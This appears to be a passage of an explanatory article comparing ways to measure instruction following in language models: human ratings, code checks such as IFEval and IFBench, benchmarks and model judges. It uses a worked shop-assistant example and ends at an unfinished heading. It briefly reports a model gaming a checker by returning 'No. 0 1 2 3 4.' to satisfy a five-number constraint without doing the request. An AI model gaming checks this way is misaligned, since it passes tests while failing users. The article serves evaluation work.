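# Measuring whether language models follow instructions: human ratings, programmatic checks, benchmarks and model judges compared

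## What instruction compliance is and the four ways to measure it

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies turn one into a product mainly by giving it instructions in a system prompt, which the developer writes in advance and the customer usually never sees. The customer then types further instructions. Instruction compliance is how closely the model's answers follow both sets of instructions. Developers need to measure it because when they reword a prompt or switch to a newer model, the answers may stop following a rule they followed before, and no one may notice until a customer complains.

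An instruction usually combines a task with conditions on how to do it, such as a word limit. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls the task the "request" and each condition, which an answer can meet or break, a "constraint". Compliance means meeting the constraints while still doing the task.

The second half of that definition rules out some odd answers. Yoon and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek V4 Pro a request and required the response to include exactly five numbers. The model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The checking code gave it full marks because it contained five numbers. Language models acting as judges rated it 2 out of 10 as an answer to the request, while they gave the same model's response without the constraint 9.33.

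*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines compliance more narrowly, as adherence to rules about an answer's format, style or structure. It distinguishes this from task accuracy, the factual correctness of the core output. The five-number answer would comply under that definition. The paper's test measures only compliance, though a few of its constraints concern content, such as reporting a product's features correctly. Either definition is workable, but figures based on one can't be applied to the other.

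Compliance also differs from general quality, because a warm, clear, helpful reply can still break a rule that matters legally. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, a 2025 benchmark paper, scores each short explanation on two ten-point scales, one for compliance and one for accuracy. An answer that meets the 35-word target exactly gets 10 for compliance even if its content is wrong, and the error lowers only its accuracy score. The paper also gives partial credit of 8 or 9 points to answers that miss the target by up to three words. Partial credit is less useful when a limit is strict, for instance because longer text overflows a box on the screen.

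### A support assistant with five rules

An online shop might use an assistant to draft replies to customers. The assistant receives the customer's message, the order record and the shop's policy document, and its system prompt contains five rules. Code can check compliance with some of these rules much better than with others.

| Rule | Can code settle it? | What code can establish | What remains |
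|---|---|---|---|
| JSON: return JSON with set fields | Fully | Whether the text parses and has every field | Nothing |
| Length: at most 120 words | Fully | The word count | Nothing, once someone has defined a word |
| Refund date: never promise one | Partly | Whether the reply contains a date or a phrase like "within five days" | Whether the phrase amounts to a promise |
| Citation: cite the policy clause that applies | Partly | Whether the reply cites a clause, and whether that clause exists | Whether it is the right clause |
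| Apology: apologise only if the company was at fault | Not at all | Whether the word "sorry" occurs | Whether it is an apology, and who was at fault |

JSON is a standard format of named fields that other software can read, and a parser either accepts a text as JSON or rejects it. The length rule is nearly as clear-cut, though somebody has to decide whether the limit covers the whole output or only the field the customer sees.

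The refund rule is harder to check with code. A search for dates will miss "you'll have your money before the weekend", which breaks the rule, and flag "we can't promise a refund by Friday", which follows it. Code can check the citation rule by comparing the cited clause with the correct one, but only if an expert has recorded the correct clause for every test message. Without that label, someone has to read the case.

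To check the apology rule, a grader has to read the reply to decide whether it apologizes, since "I'm sorry to hear that" is arguably sympathy, and read the message and the order record to decide whether the company was at fault. The rule's "only if" forbids apologies when the company was blameless, but it doesn't require one when the company was at fault. A grader who takes it to mean "if and only if" will mark some compliant replies as violations.

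Researchers make a similar distinction. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) separates hard constraints, on length and keywords, from soft ones, on method, style and structure. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) sorted every constraint in 707 instructions for AI agents (models that act through software tools) by whether code, a model or a combination of the two should check it. In a typical combination, a model finds the abstract in a longer output, and code then counts its words.

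Whether code can check an instruction also depends on the data it is given. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that a word counter works because the evidence is in the output, whereas following an instruction such as "read each file individually" leaves no trace there. If the shop added a rule to look up the order before replying, the reply would not show whether the assistant had done so, but a log of its database queries would.

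### Three kinds of grader, and a set of prompts

There are four common ways to measure how often the assistant follows its rules. People can read and mark the answers. Where the rule allows, a programmatic check can mark them instead, using code to test whether an answer meets a constraint. A model judge is a second language model prompted to decide whether an answer complies or which of two answers is better. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test prompts and a way of scoring the answers. People and model judges often work from a rubric, a written list of yes-or-no criteria.

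Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual trade-offs among code, model judges and human graders. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Model judges can handle free-form text, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibrating against human ones. Human graders set the standard but are slow and expensive. Anthropic advises using code where possible, model judges where necessary, and people sparingly, as a check on the other two. In its example test for a refund request, a model judge rates the conversation for empathy and clarity, while code checks whether the ticket is closed and the refund processed.

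People, code and model judges are all graders. A benchmark is a set of prompts that comes with a grader, which may be any of those three. Benchmarks are often listed alongside the other methods, which hides this difference. For example, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) names human evaluation, model-based evaluation and quantitative benchmarks as three parallel types, then introduces IFEval, a benchmark whose grader is code.

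*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) classifies FollowBench as using both rules and a judge. AlpacaEval relies on a judge alone. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, splits its checklist of constraints between code and judge agents. In a sample its developers assessed manually, code agreed with the manual verdict on 92.1% of items and the judge agents on 92.4%. So code doesn't always match manual assessment more often than a judge does, at least when each method grades the items that suit it.

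Evaluation software makes the same division. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a tool called Inspect, in which every evaluation combines a dataset of prompts, a solver that produces the answers, and a scorer, which may be a text comparison or a model. A developer can replace the scorer without changing the dataset.

Choosing the prompts and choosing the grader are therefore separate decisions. The shop could run a public benchmark's prompts and have its own staff mark the answers. It could also build a test set from its own instructions and customers' messages, and grade part of it with a benchmark's word-counting code. If the prompts are unlike what the shop's customers write, even a flawless grader gives an accurate figure for the wrong kind of prompt, and realistic prompts don't help if the grader can't tell whether an answer makes a promise.

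### Two pass rates

Suppose the shop runs the assistant on 200 customer messages and all five rules apply to each, making 1,000 constraints. If the answers break 50 of them, the constraint-level pass rate, the share of all constraints met, is 95%.

The prompt-level pass rate is the share of prompts for which the answer met every constraint. The share of constraints met doesn't determine it. Suppose a model answers 200 prompts with five constraints each and violates 50 of the 1,000 constraints, so it meets 95% of them. If the 50 violations fall in 50 different answers, the prompt-level pass rate is 75%. If ten answers violate all five of their constraints, it is 95%.

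The gap can be very wide in published results. Qi and colleagues found that o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, met 59.8% of constraints but fully satisfied 26.9% of instructions. Yoon and colleagues report that the small model Qwen3-4B, in its reasoning mode, met 77.8% of the criteria on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with rubrics, but had an overall pass rate of 41.1%.

o1-mini also satisfies all the constraints in an instruction more often than its constraint-level rate would suggest. Instructions in AGENTIF have about twelve constraints on average. If a model had a 60% chance of meeting each of twelve constraints, independently of the rest, it would satisfy all of them about 0.2% of the time. The actual rate is more than a hundred times higher, probably because violations cluster in the harder instructions and instructions with few constraints raise the average. Multiplying constraint-level rates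 together is therefore a poor way to estimate the prompt-level rate.

The prompt-level rate is usually more useful for deciding whether to release a product, because a customer receives a whole answer. The constraint-level rate is better for deciding what to repair, provided the developer breaks it down by rule. Purpura and colleagues tested seven models on 21 business-style constraints. All seven returned valid JSON at least 97% of the time, but their success rates for formatting the body as dashed lists ranged from 7% to 99%. Averaging the results for these two rules would hide the fact that a model almost never follows one of them.

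Some details of the counting change the result:

- Names are not standard. What Purpura and colleagues call prompt-level accuracy is the share of constraints met within one response, averaged over responses. A model can score 90% on that measure without producing a single fully compliant answer.
- Some constraints apply only sometimes. Qi and colleagues leave a conditional constraint out of the count when its condition doesn't arise. When the shop was at fault, no reply can break the apology rule, and counting those cases as passes would flatter the assistant.
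- Models give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Anthropic notes that a 75% chance of success on one run means only about a 42% chance of success on three runs in a row.

### Grader error and agreement

A pass rate is reliable only if the grader's verdicts are. A false pass is a violation that the grader scores as compliant, such as the refund "before the weekend" that a search for dates misses. A false fail is a compliant answer that the grader scores as a violation. Suppose careful experts have correctly determined that 150 of the shop's 200 answers comply, and a model judge then grades the same answers.

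| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant answers | 135 | 15 (false fails) | 150 |
| Violations | 15 (false passes) | 35 | 50 |

The judge's estimated pass rate of 75% is exactly right, even though it misjudged 30 answers, because it wrongly passed as many as it wrongly failed. These errors would no longer cancel out if the assistant got better or worse.

The judge's plain accuracy is 170 out of 200, or 85%. When 75% of answers comply, a grader that passes everything is right 75% of the time without catching any violations. Balanced accuracy accounts for this by averaging a grader's accuracy on compliant answers and its accuracy on violations. The grader that passes everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The judge in the table gets 90% and 70%, so its balanced accuracy is 80%.

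*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to prefer this measure when comparing two versions of a product. The difference a grader reports between versions is the true difference multiplied by a fixed factor, which is the grader's accuracy on compliant answers plus its accuracy on violations, minus one. For the judge in the table, the factor is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. If the shop rewrites its prompt and true compliance rises from 75% to 85%, the judge will report a rise from 75% to 81%. The grader that passes everything has a factor of zero, so it would show no improvement.

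Balanced accuracy is a rescaling of the same factor, so it ranks graders in the same order, but plain accuracy may rank them differently. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, violations made up 8.3% of a labelled set, and a judge that caught 57% of them had higher accuracy (90%) than one that caught 76% (85%). All of this assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for both versions. That assumption fails if, for example, a judge is lenient towards text from its own family of models.

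Often nobody has established the truth, and all a developer has is two raters who sometimes disagree. Raw agreement then misleads for much the same reason that accuracy does: two raters who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always, whether or not they have read the answers. Kappa is agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula:

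kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Cohen's kappa, the usual version, chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each passed answers at random at their own overall rate. If two raters each pass 75% of answers, then by chance both would pass 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of answers and both would fail 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so they would agree on 62.5%. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to read in terms of disagreement. In this example, the raters disagree 0.4 times as often as they would by chance.

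These numbers are realistic. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), Wen, Niu and colleagues had people label whether answers met each constraint. They labeled 74.6% of constraints "followed", and kappa in the first round was 0.67.

Kappa depends on how common violations are. If the two raters each passed 90% of answers and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would fall to 0.17. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to choose judges partly for this reason, and partly because it measures consistency with another rater when the aim is to match the truth. The second objection is sound for the JSON rule, since a parser can determine whether an answer complies. For the apology rule, the nearest thing to truth is what careful readers agree on, so a judge's balanced accuracy means little if the readers who labelled the answers had a low kappa among themselves.

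## Human ratings: what people agree on and what they overlook

Developers measure the accuracy of model judges, and sometimes of programmatic checks, by comparing them with human labels, so mistakes in those labels distort the results. How often people make mistakes depends partly on how the developer collects the labels and partly on which constraint they are checking.

### How developers collect labels

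Raters may be experts or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *InFoBench*. They broke 50 instructions into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains exactly ten reviews, and had three experts and three crowdworkers per task mark five models' answers. The crowdworkers' majority verdict matched the experts' 90% of the time on easy instructions and 81% on hard ones.

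Screening removes some careless raters. Zhang, Mai and colleagues tested 19 crowdworkers for *HELM Instruct*, a Stanford evaluation that scores answers from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. The crowdworkers rated 17 answers that the researchers had already scored, and the researchers kept the 16 who came within one point of their scores more than 85% of the time. That is a forgiving test on a five-point scale, and it probably detects inattention better than leniency.

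Written guidelines set out what raters should consider. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) told raters for *MCJudgeBench* to judge each constraint separately, using only the instruction, the answer and the constraint, and to give no credit for fluency when an answer breaks a constraint. *LoCar* (2026), a study of Korean in-car assistants, also required raters to write a short reason for every label, which later helped the researchers work out why raters had disagreed.

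In a careful procedure, two people label the same answers independently, discuss the cases where they differ, and let a third person decide any they can't settle. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure. *LoCar* took a majority vote of three labels instead. *AI Evals*, a guide for product teams, advises most small and medium-sized companies to let one domain expert decide alone. This is quick and avoids conflict, but with only one set of labels, agreement can't be measured and the expert's mistakes are hard to find.

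Raters can also compare two answers instead of scoring one. Zhang and colleagues point out that comparisons don't show how good either answer is. This is a serious drawback when measuring compliance, because both replies in a pair might break the instruction by promising a refund date. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compromised by showing raters two answers together but collecting a separate rating for each.

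Readers of a published study often can't tell which of these steps its authors took. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. For 18.7% of the tasks, the papers reported whether raters were trained, and for 34.1% they released the guidelines. Papers reported less detail when the labels were used to evaluate models than when they were used to build datasets.

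### Which constraints raters agree on

People agree more on whether an answer follows an instruction than on how well it does so. In *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*, Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called riSum from 100 documents, including emails, news stories and reviews. GPT-4 wrote three instructions for each document, and three models answered each instruction, which gave 900 answers. Three people rated every answer, first with a yes or no and then from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that handles scales and any number of raters), was 0.54 for the yes-or-no question and 0.11 for the scale.

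Even so, the average ratings put the three models in the same order on both questions. Much of the noise cancels out over 300 answers per model. Ratings this noisy can be used to rank models, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular reply complied.

Qin and colleagues found a similar gap. Their three experts scored answers from 1 to 5 and also went through the yes-or-no checklist. When the researchers converted both sets of ratings into verdicts on which of two models did better, kappa was 0.28 for the scores and 0.53 for the checklists. The experts always did the checklist second, so they may have agreed more partly because they knew the answers better by then. In riSum, though, the yes-or-no question came first and raters still agreed on it more.

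Labels for single constraints can be very consistent. Lee and colleagues had three people mark each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", and kappa was 0.88, compared with the 0.67 that IF-RewardBench reported for its first round. The 0.88 comes from a shared tenth of the benchmark, only about 14 instructions. An overall figure also hides large differences between kinds of constraint, which *LoCar* reports separately:

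| What three raters judged in *LoCar* | Agreement (kappa) | Items on which they split |
|---|---|---|
| Casual speech level | 0.95 | 3 of 101 |
| Response to a harmful question | 0.82 | 4 of 31 |
| Informal polite speech level | 0.80 | 14 of 96 |
| Formal polite speech level | 0.65 | 14 of 54 |
| Offering help proactively | 0.54 | 11 of 40 |
| Retaining earlier context | 0.44 | 14 of 40 |
| Asking for clarification | 0.33 | 32 of 65 |
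| Conciseness (three-point scale) | 0.27 (alpha) | not comparable |

The speech levels in this table are a matter of tone, which is often given as an example of something raters can't agree on. But Korean marks these levels largely in verb endings, so raters have something definite to look for. Conciseness has no such marker, so an instruction to "be concise" would probably produce the same disagreement among the shop's raters, while "at most 120 words" would not. Zhang and colleagues likewise found the weakest correlations on conciseness and understandability when they compared two pools of crowdworkers and two model judges.

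Much disagreement comes from the wording of the rule. In *LoCar*'s first round, raters disagreed on 696 of 1,908 items, and the researchers traced this mainly to ambiguous definitions. They dropped the affected items, rewrote the guidelines and ran a second round. The table describes the final set, so agreement under the original definitions was presumably lower.

Splitting an instruction into criteria doesn't guarantee that raters will agree. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' written answers, human raters reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 5 of 31 economics criteria and 32 of 72 medical ones. They agreed more on the overall score. Two raters can give the same overall mark for different reasons. That may be good enough for grading a student, but a developer can't tell from the mark which rule to repair.

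Conversations are somewhat harder to rate than single replies. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, reports kappas about 0.05 lower for conversations. Its crowdworkers also agreed less (0.68) than the raters who checked the subject matter (0.81), but the two groups answered different questions, so the gap may not be due to expertise.

Kappa is hard to compare between studies because it falls when one label dominates. In one language tested in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three raters were unanimous on 84% of items, yet kappa was 0.25. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to a dominant label, was 0.88 on the same labels. A shop whose assistant rarely breaks a rule will have this problem, so it should record raw agreement and the number of violations alongside kappa.

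### What raters overlook

No agreement coefficient can reveal an error that all the raters make. Some errors of this kind are predictable.

People are bad at counting while they read. One instruction in *MCJudgeBench* asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The model's second sentence, "A fox hops near a lone tree", reads naturally but contains four. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied nine practitioners as they graded a model's outputs. Five distrusted some of their own grades because they thought an automated check would do better, and the paper gives word counts as an example. The study didn't measure how often they miscounted, but code is still a better way to check the shop's 120-word limit.

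Raters can also miss a violation when the evidence lies elsewhere in a long document. To check the shop's citation rule, they have to find the right clause in the policy, and a plausible citation may tempt them to skip the search. There is little direct evidence on how raters' accuracy falls with document length, and riSum's documents are only up to about 500 words long. *AI Evals* suggests using a tool that extracts the relevant passages and links each one to its place in the original, and having a domain expert validate the extraction. If the tool leaves out the clause that applies, the rater will probably miss it too.

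Raters also miss more errors when an answer sounds confident. Hosking and colleagues tested this by adding hidden instructions that made models write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the researchers carefully marked 300 examples for each kind. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and fewer inconsistencies with the request than the researchers did. This gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't a neutral standard, because they knew what they were testing.

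A reply's assertiveness matters most for judging compliance when a constraint concerns content. A rater may miss a misstatement of the shop's policy in an assertive reply but catch the same mistake in a hesitant one. Assertiveness had no significant effect on how many formatting errors, including violations of length requirements, crowdworkers reported.

A bad first impression can also lead raters to fail a reply that followed its instructions. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different request. Raters correctly scored the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the request. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall opinion first and that it influences their separate judgements. If so, a rater who dislikes a reply's tone may be more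 likely to decide that it broke the refund rule.

### Criteria drift

Raters also change their minds about what the criteria mean, which *Who Validates the Validators?* calls criteria drift. The study's nine participants had all built products or internal tools on language models. They used EvalGen, a program that suggests criteria, generates checks for them as code or as prompts for a model judge, and keeps the checks that best match the user's grades. The default task was to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, and participants had up to 40 minutes.

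Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass an answer if most were.

Participants could also agree on a rule's wording but not its meaning. All nine had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen generated the same code for both, which checked for the hashtag character and suited only one of them.

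The paper argues that more time wouldn't have settled the criteria, because they depend on the outputs people see. This is plausible, but a single short session can't establish it. Most participants were also grading a task the researchers had supplied, with no customers or company policy to set the standard. A team with an established policy might change its criteria less.

When raters add a criterion, they have usually noticed a real problem. *AI Evals* therefore recommends reading examples before writing a detailed rubric, because raters with a checklist can overlook anything that isn't on it. Loosening a criterion to fit what the model tends to produce is the more dangerous kind of drift. If the shop's staff at first fail every reply that says "usually within five days" and later accept the phrase, the pass rate will rise even though the assistant hasn't changed. If the law forbids the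 phrase, the staff should continue to fail replies that use it.

Human labels are therefore best treated as records of how particular people read a rule at a particular time. Sticking to old grades for consistency doesn't solve the problem, and it led one participant to twice fail an output that seemed acceptable. It is better to write the new interpretation into the rubric and relabel the answers it affects, as *AI Evals* also recommends. Otherwise, a difference in scores between two versions of the product may come from a change in how the rule was read.

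### Does human agreement cap the accuracy of other methods?

*Rule Writing or Annotation*, an early paper on marking noun phrases in text, treats a person's score against a reference as effectively an upper bound for a system trained on that person's labels. Seven people scored between 84 and 93 out of 100, and programs trained on each person's work came close to that person's score. This limit is narrower than the common claim that no automatic grader can be more accurate than people are consistent with each other, since it doesn't apply to a word counter, which isn't trained on labels.

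Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test the claim that agreement between raters limits how well a model can perform, and rejected it. Suppose two raters each judge 92% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.6% of answers and both are wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.6%. They therefore agree with each other on about 85% of answers, while a flawless grader would agree with each of them on 92%.

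The raters' mistakes limit the score a flawless grader can get in a test. Measured against one of these raters, a flawless grader would appear to be 92% accurate. A grader that shared some of the rater's blind spots could score higher, so a very high score against one person's labels isn't necessarily a good sign.

The rate at which raters agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. Two raters who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. From this, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives that the average rater's accuracy can't exceed the square root of the average agreement over all pairs, including each rater paired with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement. If each pair among three raters agrees on 85% of answers, the limit is 95%. The proof assumes that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely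 to be right. High agreement doesn't show that raters are accurate, because raters who all trust confident prose can agree perfectly and be wrong.

A flawless grader can reach a higher score when it is compared with several raters combined rather than with one. If three raters are each 92% accurate and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 98% of the time. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) shows the effect with 80 raters of spoken language. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average, and a single rater correlated with the consensus at about 0.6, but the mean of all 80 was almost free of noise.

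A model judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, and kappa between pairs of them averaged 0.53. The model judge's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.73, higher than for any pair of people. The task was rating images, so the figures may not carry over to judging whether a model followed instructions.

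Adjudication can raise the limit too, mainly when raters disagree because one of them overlooked something. If one rater spots a refund promise that the other missed, pointing to the sentence usually resolves the disagreement. The gain can be small. The best model tested by Kunilovskaya and colleagues matched adjudicated labels 79.9% of the time and the individual labels given before adjudication 74.8%, but alpha hardly differed (0.606 and 0.602). Adjudicators normally see only the disagreements, so a violation that both raters missed stays in the data as a pass. Rechecking a sample of the answers on which raters agreed would catch some of these violations.

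The claim is closest to true when the rule is ambiguous. If the shop's raters disagree about whether "I'm sorry to hear that" is an apology, a more accurate grader can't find the right answer, because the shop hasn't decided what the rule means. An adjudicator who rules on the phrase makes that decision, but unless it is added to the rubric, the next pair of raters will disagree again.

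## Programmatic checks: what code can verify and what it misses

A programmatic check returns the same result every time it runs on the same answer, so it avoids the inattention and disagreement that affect human raters. But the developer has to decide exactly what a rule means before seeing the answers, and a mistake in that decision affects every answer of the same kind. The best-known collection of such checks is the IFEval benchmark.

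### How IFEval works

Zhou and colleagues began with 25 types of constraint that a short program can check. These include word, sentence and paragraph counts, required and forbidden keywords, the language of the response, JSON format, all capitals and a ban on commas. Each type has its own checking function.

The researchers wrote the benchmark's 541 prompts by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to each simple request, such as writing an essay. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed. They also used it to rephrase the remaining prompts so that a model couldn't do well just by recognizing one wording. Then they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

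The benchmark stores each prompt with the names of the functions that check the answer and the values they need. Zhou and Shbita reproduce a prompt for a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation and no more than two uses of the letter "i". It is stored with the name of the letter-counting function, the letter "i" and the condition "less than 3". The scoring program runs each function on the answer, records a pass or a fail, and computes both the constraint-level and prompt-level pass rates.

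Strict scoring tests the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which causes some false fails. If a prompt asks for an email ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks used for bold prevent a match. Loose scoring therefore tests eight versions of the answer and passes it if any of them passes. The versions cover every combination of deleting the asterisks, the first line and the last line, including deleting none of them. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives a typical case, in which correct JSON after an opening line like "Sure, here is the answer:" fails strict scoring and passes loose scoring.

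Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring also creates false passes. A 125-word reply would pass a 120-word limit if its first line were a five-word greeting. In their 2023 tests, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring, so two models should be compared using the same version.

### New constraints in IFBench

By 2025, IFEval no longer separated the best models well. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured GPT-5 at 95.9%. Some models had also been trained on the types of constraint that IFEval tests. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) note that the developers of Nemotron-4 340B reported generating training data from IFEval's list of constraint types. Such training could improve a model's performance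 on those 25 types without making it better at following other constraints.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test for this. They asked people who use language models which constraints they had tried, wrote others to cover skills like counting and copying, and kept the 58 new types that a Python function could verify. One requires every Nth word to be in French, and another requires two statements for every question. The researchers attached the constraints to previously unpublished requests from chatbot users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. The benchmark has 300 prompts and, like IFEval, uses strict and loose scoring. In a second setting, the model receives a request and an existing answer, and must rewrite the answer to meet a constraint.

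GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench, although some much smaller models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because they deliberately chose hard constraints for IFBench. For example, keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions, as IFBench requires, is harder than avoiding commas, as IFEval requires.

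The IFBench paper's training experiments are better evidence. In one, a model trained on different numbers from those in the test (for example, limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20) scored consistently lower than a model trained on the test's range. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores therefore probably reflects both overfitting and difficulty. IFBench's functions are now public too, so developers could train on its constraints as they did on IFEval's.

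### Two checks for the support assistant

Public benchmarks don't contain the shop's rules, so it would have to write its own checks. *LIFT* (2026), a paper on instructions that apply to part of an answer, notes that IFEval's constraints apply to the whole answer and don't test content. The shop's length rule may cover only the text the customer sees, and its refund rule concerns content. Simple checks for the two rules might look like this:

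```
check_length(output):
    reply = parse_json(output)["reply"]
    pass if count_words(reply) <= 120, otherwise fail

check_refund_date(output):
    reply = lowercase(parse_json(output)["reply"])
    banned = [any date, any weekday, "tomorrow", "within <number> days"]
    fail if reply contains anything in banned, otherwise pass
```

Like any search for dates, the second check misses paraphrased promises and rejects replies that decline to give a date. It also rejects dates that have nothing to do with the refund:

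| Sentence in the reply | Breaks the rule? | Verdict of the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your refund will arrive by Friday." | Yes | Fail | Correct |
| "The money will be back in your account before your holiday." | Yes | Pass | False pass |
| "We can't say whether the refund will arrive by Friday." | No | Fail | False fail |
| "Your parcel left our warehouse on 3 May." | No | Fail | False fail |

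Fixing one kind of error tends to cause the other. If the check looks for dates only in sentences that contain the word "refund", it will correctly pass the sentence about the parcel but wrongly pass "You'll have the money by Friday". If the shop adds "before your holiday" to the list, the check will fail a reply asking the customer to return an item before their holiday. It helps to keep a file of such sentences with their correct verdicts and run the check on all of them after every edit.

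The length check is more dependable, but it assumes that spaces separate words. It could count only a few words in a long Chinese reply and pass it as under the limit. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that translating the prompts and reusing English checks wasn't good enough for *MM-IFEval-Pro*, their benchmark in English and Chinese. Their length check counts words between spaces in English and characters in Chinese.

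Both checks also depend on a JSON parser. A strict parser will reject the whole output if the model adds a friendly opening line to valid JSON or wraps it in code-formatting marks. This is a false fail if the software that receives the replies removes such additions. If it doesn't, the customer gets no reply and the verdict is right. The shop can avoid the discrepancy by using the product's own parser in the check. It also has to decide how to count a parsing failure, because neither check can run without the parsed reply and one formatting slip could count as three violations.

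Xiao and colleagues describe a similar problem in general benchmarks for models that read images. A model may get no credit for a right answer because the scoring code doesn't recognize its form. A low score may therefore reflect the format of the answers more than their content.

### Faults in published checks

Even a widely used benchmark contains faulty checks. Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval by hand, drew on reports from its users, and found a small number of flawed prompts of four kinds:

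- One prompt required the character "#" at least four times, but the function could count only the letters a to z.
- Another asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the stored condition was fewer than six. An answer that followed the instruction failed, and one that broke it passed.
- A third asked for exactly six asterisks and then showed seven.
- A fourth told the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to use no commas.

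Flaws like these made little difference when models failed a quarter of the prompts. A model that scores 95.9% fails only about 22 of the 541 prompts, so a few faulty checks could change how the best models rank. Dong and colleagues corrected the flaws before building their own test, in which slight changes to the prompts lowered scores by up to 61.8%.

When an answer fails a check, developers often blame the model first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, found 28 defects in its own checks and other benchmark materials. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. One useful warning sign of a defect was several answers failing in the same way.

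Anthropic similarly advises that a test is probably broken if a leading model never passes it in many attempts. It recommends keeping a reference answer for each test and confirming that the answer passes every check. Xiao and colleagues automated a version of this by having a model answer each new prompt and keeping the prompt only if the answer passed all the prompt's checks. This removes impossible prompts, but also possible ones that were too hard for that model, so it can make a benchmark easier.

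### Why "AAA" scores 17.55

A check can work as intended and still pass a useless answer. Zhou and Shbita, two IBM researchers, tested a baseline that responds "AAA" to every instruction. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, compared with 19.72 listed on a public leaderboard for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model.

Many of IFEval's constraints forbid or limit something, so a three-letter answer such as "AAA" will rarely violate them. It contains no commas or forbidden words, and it is shorter than any maximum length. It also passes the prompt that asks for a story with at most two uses of the letter "i", because the code counts the letter but doesn't check whether the response is a story. It fails constraints that require something, such as a title or at least 400 words.

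This result mainly concerns low scores. OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 to follow instructions, and no constant answer could approach the scores of current models. But the result confirms that IFEval measures only whether an answer meets the constraints, which is half of compliance as defined here. The other half matters more when developers train models against such checks, because the quality of the answers can fall.

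The shop's rules have the same weakness. An assistant that always returned valid JSON with an empty reply would meet the JSON, length, refund and apology rules, giving it a constraint-level pass rate of 80%. Its prompt-level pass rate would be zero, but only because one rule requires it to cite a policy clause. Before testing any model, the shop can score an empty reply to see how many of its checks that reply passes. It still needs to check whether a reply helps the customer, which code alone probably can't do. Zhou and Shbita recommend using a model judge for such questions of meaning and recording which method graded each constraint.

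### Passing without obeying

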